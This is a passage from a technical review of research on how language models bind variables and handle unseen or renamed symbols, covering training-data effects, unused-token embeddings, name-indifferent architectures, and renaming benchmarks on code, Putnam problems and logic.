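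Li and Webb then trained a network with no attention. It reached 100% in all five runs, though it needed about 40,000 steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate also fell as role-token bias increased. They conclude that the data, rather than the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

This holds for short puzzles of fixed length. The network without attention had room for only 16 tokens and learned separate weights for each position, so it could not process a longer text. It is also unclear how this network solves the task, because equal flip rates show only that both kinds of network respond to a change of role vector. The steps that follow could be quite different. In larger models, Enouen and Galhotra found that the design does affect how much retrieval relies on position or names.

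The training data also had an effect in a binding task. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for questions about the first and second pairs. The model then gave the other entity's attribute in 100% of cases without role-token bias, but in 44% when every token was only ever an entity or only ever an attribute. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. It was also 100% in a network without attention.

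The explanation for the puzzles doesn't apply to the fall to 44%, because the biased data still require binding. Knowing that Bob is always an entity isn't enough to tell whether Bob is tall. The model may instead have learned to assign identifiers partly by recognising which tokens are entities. Ordinary language has a similar bias, since "Alice" is nearly always a person. Li and Webb interpret the swapped vectors as binding IDs, but the vectors could equally encode whether the pair comes first or second.

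### Image training and retrieval by name

Buzeta and colleagues studied how training on images affects retrieval from text. In their task, the model might be given a list containing a red circle and a green triangle, then told that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. When asked about red, it should answer item A. They trained small 12-layer transformers on lists of up to eight shapes and tested them on longer ones.

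| Training | Accuracy on longer lists | Main form of retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% | position |
| Text with noise | 57.5% | position |
| Text, images, then text again | 69.5% | name |
| The same, with noise at the end | 83.6% | name |

The model trained on text alone located red and the circle separately, each in the first pair, and then selected the item with the matching position. It never linked red to the circle directly. After image training, the vector at "circle" also contained "red". Some models then passed the colour along to find the item, while others passed the shape.

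Buzeta and colleagues think images discourage retrieval by position because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture. But images also take up many tokens, so the improvement might come from training on longer inputs. To test this, they inserted 100 meaningless tokens between pairs of words and prevented the model from attending to them. The added tokens improved accuracy on longer lists, but the model still relied mainly on position.

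However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. Before the models received any images, they were trained with noise and on the extra task of naming the shape that went with a colour or the colour that went with a shape. That task teaches the link the models later used, so it may have contributed to the shift.

Pretrained models show a similar difference. On one text-only retrieval test, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% and its vision-language counterpart 76.0%. Buzeta and colleagues also divided the effect of retrieval by name by that of retrieval by position:

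| Model | Text-only version | Vision-language version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The first two differences are small, and the paired models may differ in more than their training on images. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the irregularity of ordinary text acts like noise, which could help explain the mixture of position, name and pointer that *Mixing Mechanisms* found in pretrained models.

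They call retrieval by name "symbolic", but it depends on recognising and copying a particular colour or shape, so it is not symbolic in Li and Webb's sense. Retrieval by position, in contrast, ignores the names. The image-trained models did better on longer lists, but this does not mean they would do better with new or similar names.

### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models can show that a certain kind of data is enough to produce a mechanism, but a large model may solve the same problem differently. Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama-3.1 70B, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, the transformers kept the two query tokens in separate subspaces, and their later layers rotated these subspaces according to the rule so that the right token became the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads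 require training data with more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies.

Transformers trained differently can differ in which tasks they can do, as well as in how they do them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared small transformers trained for a set of tasks with five pretrained language models that had to answer the same tasks without intermediate reasoning. The small models learned to find the majority value in a list and to look up an item by its number, but the pretrained models failed at both as the lists grew. A pretrained model could tell whether a graph contained a given connection, which the small models failed to learn when trained only on the final answers.

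Some findings do carry over. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of training updates after which induction heads appear:

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. It worked for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters but remains untested in the largest models. Aoyama and colleagues trained the models of up to 350 million parameters themselves and used existing ones for the larger sizes. Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve its predictions. In further experiments with a small model, induction heads depended on how often tokens recurred and, even more, on how reliably the same token followed them.

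Mechanisms learned from artificial data can also help with real text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained models first on patterns from simulated grids of cells, then on language. After the first stage, the models had 22 times as many heads resembling induction heads as untrained models, and most of the benefit for language came from the attention weights.

Fine-tuning can directly test how data affects a large model. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analysed a simplified model that switches between memory and context, then produced similar behaviour in a full language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts. A comparable test of binding would fine-tune a model to associate some names with particular roles, then test it with those names swapped.

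## Symbols the model never saw in training

Training a model on names that swap roles discourages it from tying a name to a role, but the model still sees every name many times. The hardest test of whether a model can process symbols independently of their content uses tokens it never saw in training. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer can pass this test when it only has to classify a pattern, but found that outputting an unseen symbol is much harder.

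### Classifying a pattern

Template tasks are problems with placeholders that any symbol can fill. One template is "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", with the label +1. Another ends in "print(β)" and has the label −1. Ordinary variable names replace the Greek letters in training, and testing uses names that never occurred in training. Different placeholders always get different names.

The simplest task has the templates αα, labelled +1, and αβ, labelled −1. Suppose the training examples are AA, BB, AB and BA, and the model must then label CC and CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a fully connected network, which has no attention, fails at this however much data it gets. In effect, it judges how similar two strings are by the symbols they share at the same positions, and CC shares none with either AA or AB. A transformer also compares the positions within a string. The tables below have a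 1 wherever two positions contain the same symbol:

```
AA    1 1        AB    1 0
      1 1              0 1
```

CC has the same table as AA, and CD has the same table as AB, so a transformer can label both correctly. The theorem limits its error on any string that fits a template, whichever symbols the string contains:

error ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is roughly the chance that the limit fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity of the data, ρ, is one divided by the share of a template's examples that contain its most common symbol. If 1,000 symbols are equally likely to fill two placeholders, each symbol occurs in one of every 500 examples, so ρ is 500. The error approaches zero only if both n and ρ grow. A million examples with the same few names would not be enough, which fits Li and Webb's results on varied data.

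The proof assumes a finite number of templates, with no string fitting more than one. It also assumes a transformer with one layer and infinite width, in which training changes only the final weights and leaves the attention weights at their random starting values. The theorem therefore shows that attention makes the pattern learnable, but it doesn't describe how a real language model learns it.

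### Copying an unseen symbol

In the copying task, the only template is α, and the correct output is α. The model trains on A, B and C and must then copy D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed a model with a single attention layer that uses the same vectors for input and output. They proved that if the vectors have many dimensions, improving on A, B and C at the start of training barely improves the model's performance on D.

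Learning to copy A adds roughly the term w_A w_Aᵀ to the matrix that determines what a head copies, where w_A is the vector for A. Applied to w_A, this term gives w_A. Applied to w_D, the vector for an unseen symbol D, it gives w_A(w_A · w_D), which is close to zero because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the term doesn't help the head copy D. Exoo and colleagues' formula for matching variables has the same limitation with unseen symbols.

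The proposed remedy adds bI to the matrix, where I is the identity matrix and b is a learned number. The identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so increasing b helps the model copy D as well as A. A similar term, aI, in the matrix that compares queries with keys helps a head match identical tokens. On several template tasks, these changes reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten.

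The added terms also helped slightly with ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added 288 parameters to the 117 million in GPT-2 and trained it on Wikipedia articles. The change lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some heads in the standard pretrained GPT-2 already had matrices with a strong diagonal, which resembles the added terms. This might explain why the pretrained model learned a template task faster than an untrained model did.

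### Why unseen tokens become alike

When a problem contains two unseen variables, the model must also tell them apart. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues found that training makes this difficult by giving all unseen tokens nearly the same output vector.

The reason lies in how training adjusts these vectors. At the end of the network, the model has a state h, and each token i has an output vector w_i. The token's score is h · w_i, and its probability after the softmax is p_i. If the correct token is y, the loss is −ln p_y, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes each output vector by

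−η(p_i − [i = y])h

The square brackets equal 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, so the correct token's vector moves towards h and every other vector moves away from it. An unseen token is never correct, so its vector only moves away from h, and the vectors of all unseen tokens move away from the same states. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, also reduces the differences between the vectors. Only tokens that occur in the data regain these differences, which happens whenever they are the correct answer.

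In a made-up example of the effect, the vectors of two unseen tokens, U and V, start out perpendicular, and the model's states all point along the first coordinate.

| | U | V | Cosine similarity | U's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| After being pushed away | (−3, 1, 0) | (−3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| With weight decay as well | (−3, 0.5, 0) | (−3, 0, 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.08 |

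In the last row, weight decay has halved the coordinates that distinguish the tokens, while further pushes have kept the first coordinate at −3. The last column gives the difference between the two tokens' scores when the model's final state has length one and points exactly at U. A softmax over just these two tokens would give U 73% of the probability at the start but only 52% by the end, even though the final state points at the right token both times.

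Lazić and colleagues proved that one step of gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ changes the distance between two unseen tokens' vectors by at most this factor:

1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here r is the maximum possible length of h, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example. The vectors are certain to move closer together once r²p is less than λ. With 1,024 dimensions, a typical layer normalisation gives an r² of about 1,024, so for λ = 0.001, p must fall below about one in a million. A model that fits its data well can reach this because it learns never to predict the unseen tokens.

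The proof covers plain gradient descent, but most transformers are trained with AdamW, a more complex method. In experiments with AdamW, the vectors of 100 unseen tokens still became much more alike than those of other tokens, especially with layer normalisation before the output. This happened even without weight decay, as in the second row of the example.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, had already used the shared movement to find poorly trained tokens in released models. They point out that if a model uses one table of vectors for both input and output, unseen tokens also have similar input vectors. With separate tables, their input vectors stay near their starting values or shrink towards zero.

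### Logic problems with unseen names

Lazić and colleagues tested how transformers handle unseen symbols in problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" They trained 10-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters to write out each reasoning step before answering. The problems had up to 20 symbols and 40 rules, and each symbol was a single token from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600. The researchers then replaced either the symbol in the question or all the symbols with tokens the models had not seen in training.

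The standard models did well with familiar symbols but failed both tests. Given the fact "enchanting" and the rule "If enchanting then U", where U is an unseen token, one model wrote "If enchanting then perfect" in its reasoning and eventually answered no. It had learned never to output U, so it substituted a familiar word. In other cases, a model left the unseen token out of its list of facts. Most errors were a "no" where the answer was "yes", as we would expect if proof steps were missing.

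To make copying easier, the researchers added heads that copy a token's original input vector directly to the output, a variation on Boix-Adserà and colleagues' remedy. They combined these heads with several ways of keeping the vectors apart.

| Token vectors | Standard model | With copy heads |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with any unseen symbol | Handles one unseen symbol if trained on 9,600 symbols, but fails when all are unseen |
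| Fixed at random starting values | Generalises | Generalises more accurately or with fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps | Generalises with enough training symbols | Generalises |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Generalises, except with 150 training symbols |

With fixed vectors, a small transformer can therefore pass the third test of content-independence and reason about several symbols it has never seen. The last row complicates the explanation, however, because the models with copy heads still distinguished the unseen tokens after the resets stopped and the tokens' vectors became similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Lazić and colleagues suggest that these models attend to the right token sharply enough to distinguish it despite the similarity.

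Anand and colleagues, who introduced the temporary resets, argue instead that the resets help because the model can't store a token's role in a vector that can change at any time, so it has to work out the role from context. Their experiments show that similarity isn't the only obstacle. The MultiBERTs could no longer sort random vectors into nouns and adjectives, even though those vectors had not been through training and so could not have become alike.

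### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

The Gemma 3 models have 99 unused tokens, to which developers can assign their own meanings. Lazić and colleagues compared these tokens' vectors with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group.

| Model size | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
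| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The effect exists at every size but is much weaker in the larger models, whose vectors have more dimensions. Lazić and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were English adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. The unused tokens' similar vectors may explain the difference, but adjectives and letters are also more familiar, and letters are common variable names. Giving the unused tokens new random vectors before fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

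### Building in indifference to names

Another approach is to design a model so that names can't matter. This requires a formal definition of renaming. Let V be the vocabulary, divided into interchangeable tokens, such as variables, and all the others. A renaming is a one-to-one function f from V onto itself that may exchange the interchangeable tokens but leaves the others as they are. Two problems with their answers, (x, y) and (x′, y′), are alpha-equivalent if some renaming gives x′ = f(x) and y′ = f(y). A model M is indifferent to names if, for every input and every renaming,

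M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

For example, if the model solves "a and not b" with "a true, b false", it must solve "b and not a" with "b true, a false".

*Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Gol, 2025) encourages this behaviour by building each variable's vector from two parts. All variables share a learned part, which identifies them as variables. The other part is random and only tells them apart. Because the random parts change at every training step, the model can't learn anything specific to one variable. A new variable gets the shared part and its own random part. Training took 13% longer than with ordinary vectors. The method doesn't guarantee this behaviour, since a different random draw can still change the answer.

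Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, do guarantee it. Their transformer processes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each variable:

```
input           a and not b
stream for a    THIS and not OTHER
stream for b    OTHER and not THIS
```

All streams use the same weights. They exchange information through an average, which doesn't depend on their order, but at each variable's own position the model uses that variable's stream instead. The score for outputting a comes from the stream for a. Renaming the variables only changes the order of the streams, so the variables in the answer are renamed in the same way. This guarantees that the model's answers are consistent across names, though it could still make the same mistake under every name.

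To measure consistency, both studies use alpha-covariance:

1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of renamed versions of a problem, and u is the number of distinct answers after translating them back to the original names. If six versions produce two distinct answers, the score is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

Işık and Li tested the models on finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, and on a similar task in temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. In the biased training data, the variables first appeared in the same order in every answer. The table gives percentages, with consistency measured on problems with five variables.

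| Model and training data | Formulas: correct | Formulas: consistent | Temporal logic: correct | Temporal logic: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.6 | 76.0 | 98.2 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary, biased data | 41.6 | 10.7 | 34.1 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary, biased data with random renaming | 93.9 | 93.2 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Random vectors, biased data | 93.3 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 98.3 |
| Parallel streams, biased data | 98.0 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
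| GPT-5.2 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 86.8 | 77.6 |

Randomly renaming variables during training recovers most of the lost accuracy without changing the architecture. Inconsistent answers can also still be correct. A formula can have many solutions, and GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, nearly always found one, but it found a different one for almost every renaming.

The two designs' scores differ more when the formulas are longer and have ten variables instead of the five used in training. On formulas, the parallel streams scored 95.05% and the random vectors 77.70%. In temporal logic both scored just over 90%, probably because the hard part there is reasoning about time rather than relating variables to each other.

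The streams are resource-intensive because attention requires more computation as the number of variables grows. Going from five variables to ten raised memory use from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes, while an ordinary model's use rose from 3.1 to 3.2. Işık and Li consider the method impractical for programs with hundreds of variables. The method also can't invent a variable that isn't in the input, which rules out many proofs and most programming. Işık and Li also converted ordinary models trained on the two tasks to a simpler version of the design. After one round of fine-tuning, accuracy on problems with five variables fell from 98.0% to 94.8% in temporal logic and from 95.6% to 87.5% on formulas, but the models could then handle ten variables.

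### When names carry meaning

Işık and colleagues acknowledge that indifference to names can be harmful. A program may run identically if "electricity bill" and "water bill" change places, but a reader or a model can learn from the names what each number is for. In ordinary language, most words are not interchangeable, so someone has to specify which tokens are. Lazić and colleagues found that losing the information in words hurts prediction on web text, where small transformers with fixed random vectors did considerably worse than those with trained vectors. Copy heads helped slightly.

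A model would ideally use what it knows about a familiar name and rely on context for an unfamiliar one. Anand and colleagues tried to teach GPT-2 to do both by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At each step, they replaced about 10% of the tokens' vectors with random ones, then restored the originals. The model became much better at syllogisms in which one term was a random vector and did about as well as before on ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on the same text without the random vectors left its accuracy on the unfamiliar terms low. The method is promising because it preserves the model's knowledge of words, but the test covered only one simple kind of argument.

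### Unseen tokens and unfamiliar words

A made-up name such as "glorp" usually consists of tokens the model saw in training. A tokenizer might split it into "gl" and "orp", and training has adjusted the vectors of both pieces many times. The theory of similar vectors therefore doesn't apply to most invented names, or to familiar names in unfamiliar roles.

It does apply to reserved tokens like those in Gemma 3, and to some that ordinary text can produce. Developers often build the tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model, so a string common in the first dataset can be almost absent from the second. Reddit usernames are a well-known example. Other such tokens are fragments left over from building longer ones. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens to which a model gave less than a 1% probability even in prompts designed to make it repeat them. These typically made up 0.1–1%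 of the vocabulary.

GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo 7B share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX, which was trained on the same data as the tokenizer, had 10 such tokens among the 993 most suspicious. OLMo, which was trained on different data, had 178.

Newer models have the problem too. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, reports that when these models had to repeat the token " Nameeee", they mistook it for an emoji or a mathematical expression. According to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, GPT-5, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The two words are related in meaning, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token, which would make it poorly trained rather than unseen. Anand and colleagues found that rare tokens can fail in much the same way. When a few words dominated the training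 data, their small model did well on common words but failed completely on the rarest. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Models can also make mistakes with a new name that is split into familiar pieces. Lazić and colleagues trained models on logic problems whose symbols were strings of up to five letters, with each letter a separate token. The models handled new strings of familiar lengths well, but accuracy fell when the strings were even one letter longer than any in training. Models trained on strings of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer strings short. Those trained on strings of up to four or five letters did worse when the symbol in the question began with the same letters as another symbol, such as "abcde" and "abcdf". Long variable names in real programs could cause the same errors,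 even if the model has seen every piece of them.

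## Renaming tests on code, mathematics and logic

Changing the names in a problem can change a model's answer, even when the new names are made of familiar tokens. Researchers test this by renaming the variables in code and competition mathematics, or by replacing the terms in a logical argument. Accuracy usually falls, by less than one point to about 40 points, depending on the model, the task and what the new names mean.

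### Three explanations for a lower score

These two programs do the same thing:

```
total = 0                 maximum = 0
for p in prices:          for p in prices:
    total = total + p         maximum = maximum + p
print(total)              print(maximum)
```

If the prices are 2, 5 and 4, both print 11. A model that gets only the left-hand program right could have gone wrong in three ways:

- Lost binding: the model fails to link "maximum" in one line to the value it received in another, so it loses track of the running total.
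- Overridden binding: the model makes the right links, but the meaning of "maximum" takes over and it answers 5, the largest price.
- Lost information: the word "total" had helped the model recognise a sum. Without it, the model has to work through the loop and makes a mistake in the arithmetic.

All three produce a wrong answer, so a lower score can't show which one occurred. Other evidence can, because the explanations predict different things.

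| Evidence | Lost binding | Overridden binding | Lost information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names, such as v1 | More errors | Few extra errors | More errors |
| Misleading names | Errors in no particular direction | Errors that fit the name's meaning | Errors in no particular direction |
| Questions that need the links but not the name's meaning | More errors | Extra errors only if the name misleads | Few extra errors |
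| The link inside the model when the answer is wrong | Missing or wrong | Correct | Correct |

Checking the last row requires access to the model's activations. A researcher could also patch the link from a run with the original names into a run with the new ones. This should fix the answer if the model had lost the link, and change little if the link was already correct. Most renaming studies examine only answers, so they can use only the first three rows.

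*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) adds a control by renaming each program in two ways. One version replaces every name consistently. The other picks a new name at each occurrence, which destroys the links between a variable's definition and its uses. A model must be following at least some of those links if it does much better on the consistent version, and is probably not using them if it does equally badly on both.

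Scores can also fall because the model had memorised the original problem or because a new name splits into an unusual sequence of tokens. Renaming doesn't fully remove the benefit of memorisation, either. *ALIAS* (2026) renames specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and the renamed copies have a median similarity of 0.81 to the originals, where 1 means identical.

### Predicting what a program returns

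*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested 14 models on predicting what short Python functions return for a given input. It then replaced the identifiers with random names that are common in real Python projects, so the new names were familiar but usually irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original names | Random common names |
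|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B (distilled) | 66.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro's drop is small enough to be due to chance. Predicting a function's output normally requires tracking its variables, so this result suggests that a strong model from late 2025 could track variables in short functions even with irrelevant names.

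Renaming lowered GPT-5.2's score by 23 points, but other changes had a similar effect, so the fall is not clear evidence of a problem with binding in particular. The model scored 76.4% when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and altered the syntax, for example by inserting code that never runs, and 79.6% when they changed only the inputs. Even with the original code and inputs, it scored 76.2% when they also prompted it to track types and consider whether the code would raise an error. GPT-5.2 was therefore sensitive to many kinds of change, or had partly memorised this benchmark in its usual form.

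### Neutral and misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared neutral names with misleading ones. Their framework, Face/Off, renames only the identifiers that a program itself defines, using either placeholders such as func0 and var0 or names from an unrelated program.

In one task, the model chose between a correct description and a description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. In another, the model had to complete a function. The models are older, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

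| Model | Description: original | Description: placeholders | Description: misleading | Completion: original | Completion: placeholders | Completion: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

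The description task gives good evidence that names can override the code. Placeholders and misleading names both remove the information in the original names, but placeholders lowered the scores of three of the four models by less than half a point, while misleading names lowered them by 20 to 25 points. When the models wrote their own summaries, misleading names also moved the wording towards the unrelated program, though the summaries stayed closer to the correct description.

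Losing the information in names also hurts performance. When the models had to judge whether a single description fitted the code, placeholders alone lowered their scores by 5 to 11 points. An original name such as "bubble_sort" almost gives away what the code does, and in this test the models had no second description to compare.

Completion is harder to interpret because a function's name can be the main clue to what it should do. One function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance from the mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly when the names were placeholders. When the names came from a program about even and odd numbers, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the existing line computed an average.

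Shen and colleagues also renamed one identifier at a time. Renaming functions damaged summaries the most, even though function names occurred only 1.1 times per program on average, compared with 3.3 times for parameters. If lost binding were the main problem, renaming identifiers that recur should do more damage, because a name that occurs only once has no later use to link to. Function names also tend to describe the whole program, which fits either of the other two explanations.

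In a control task, models had to identify the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in code where the surrounding operations already determined the answer. They had to connect the variable to those operations but didn't need to know what its name meant. Across 317 variables and three models, renaming changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models could therefore usually connect a renamed variable to the operations around it. The test was easy, though, with only 15 possible answers and mostly simple types.

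Warning the models about misleading names, or telling them to replace the names with placeholders first, reduced the names' effect on summaries but did not remove it. Fine-tuning smaller models on code with placeholders also helped, but made their summaries of ordinary code somewhat worse.

### Models and people

People also use names to understand code, so *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the outputs of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two best models and for the students, with the students grouped by self-reported experience.

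| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Uninformative names lowered the two models' accuracy by at most one point, while misleading names lowered it by 11 to 12 points. This again suggests that the models could follow the variables but that the meaning of the new names interfered. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop was in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, compared with 70% to 65% in Python.

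Le and colleagues suggest that the experts did better with misleading names because they relied on the code's structure. No model showed a similar improvement. But the experts were only some of the 50 students, so chance may explain part of their gain.

The study found no consistent change in models' confidence in their wrong answers after misleading renaming. With a larger set of programs, confidence fell in 26 of 50 problems and rose in 24. A misleading name can therefore change an answer without making the model more certain of it, although we might expect greater confidence if names override the code.

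### Wrong names beside correct comments

A model can keep a wrong name even when it seems to understand the code. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Guzmán Lorenzo tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a JavaScript program that simulates forces between points. He renamed "repulsion", the force that pushes points apart, to "attraction", and "damping" to "amplification". He then obfuscated the program, scrambling its structure and encoding its names, and asked Claude to make it readable again.

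Claude kept both wrong names, "attraction" and "amplification", in all 12 runs of one experiment, including nine in which the prompt told it to check the names. Across a wider set of runs, 15 of 17 responses had a wrong name in the code but a correct description in the comments, such as "Repulsion force strength" next to "attraction". When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead, Claude kept "attraction" in one of five runs and "amplification" in none.

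The comments are evidence that Claude had not lost track of the variable bindings, since it had apparently worked out what the variables did. They don't show that the meaning of "attraction" overrode this understanding. Claude was just as likely to keep "combustion", which has nothing to do with the program, as "attraction", but it replaced a full set of engineering terms with correct ones. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that Claude treated the recovered names as a source text to translate. Keeping the names may even be right if the aim is to recover what the file contained.

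A second program, which finds the shortest route across a grid, gave similar results. The evidence comes from only two programs and mostly from one model. Guzmán Lorenzo also scored the comments himself, knowing which names were wrong.

### An internal signal that survives renaming

Comments give only indirect evidence of what a model represents. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to look for a variable's role in a program. For example, a "gatherer" accumulates values, as a variable named "total" normally would, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, as "maximum" would.

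The researchers trained probes to detect 11 variable roles from the residual streams of five models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a variable with the role higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes averaged about 0.91 on each model. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names, AUROC fell by only 0.006 to 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887 on the renamed sample. The AUROC of a classifier that used only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492.

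The activations therefore contain much more information about a variable's role than its name provides. This makes it less likely that models lose track of what a variable does whenever its name changes. But Vasson and colleagues renamed only the target variable and left the other names and comments unchanged. They also didn't test misleading names, which caused most of the performance loss in the behavioural studies.

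The probes' signal also only partly reflects how a variable behaves. When the researchers edited programs so that a variable no longer had its role, the probes usually ranked the original above the edited version. But at their normal thresholds, they still detected the old role in 68–71% of the edited programs. They may be responding partly to the surrounding code, which hardly changed.

It is also unclear whether the models use this signal when they write code. Changing related directions in the activations often changed the roles of variables in the generated programs, but usually broke the programs too. When the programs still passed their tests, these changes to the activations showed no clear advantage over random changes. The probes read a variable's general role rather than its current value, so they can't show whether a model that predicted the wrong output had lost that value.

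### Renamed competition problems

Mathematicians can call a quantity almost anything, provided that they define it. To test whether models can cope with this, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, set between 1938 and 2024. One problem is about a buoy with volume V, radius r and height h. In the four versions, the names are:

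- helpful: "volume", "radius" and "altitude"
- unrelated: "calendar", "monument" and "daybreak"
- misleading: "surfacearea" for the volume, "perimeterlength" for the radius and "depthvalue" for the height
- garbled: strings such as "qzxwvtnp"

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first row averages the results for all 18 models in the main study. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, on a sample of 100 problems.

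| Model | Helpful | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 |
| o3 | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.5 | −4.7 | −8.1 | −11.8 |

Unlike in the code studies, misleading names were hardly worse on average than unrelated or garbled ones, so little of the loss is explained by a name's usual meaning overriding its assigned one. Garbled names remove useful information, but they are also long and hard to copy. They could make a model lose a binding, or just make it more likely to mistype a name during a long proof. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the drop in performance with garbled names was statistically significant.

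Hao and colleagues also rewrote each problem so that the setting and the answer changed but the plan of the proof stayed the same. This lowered the models' scores by a median of 10.3 points, far more than any renaming did, although some of the rewritten problems were probably harder. Tracking unfamiliar names was therefore not the main difficulty for these models.

Chance explains many of the individual failures. Even when the new names were helpful, the models missed 30% of the problems they had originally solved. But their overall accuracy barely changed, because they also solved problems they had previously missed. When the researchers asked four models again about problems they had failed, the models got about a quarter of them right.

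Giving the models the opening of an expert's solution, written in the new names, raised this to 35% to 44%, depending on the type of renaming. The opening of the model's own earlier, correct solution, also in the new names, gave 23% to 31%, which was not a significant improvement. Confusion about the names is unlikely to be the main cause, since the model's own opening used them correctly but helped little. The expert's opening also revealed part of the plan. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four, was an exception, benefiting more from its own opening.

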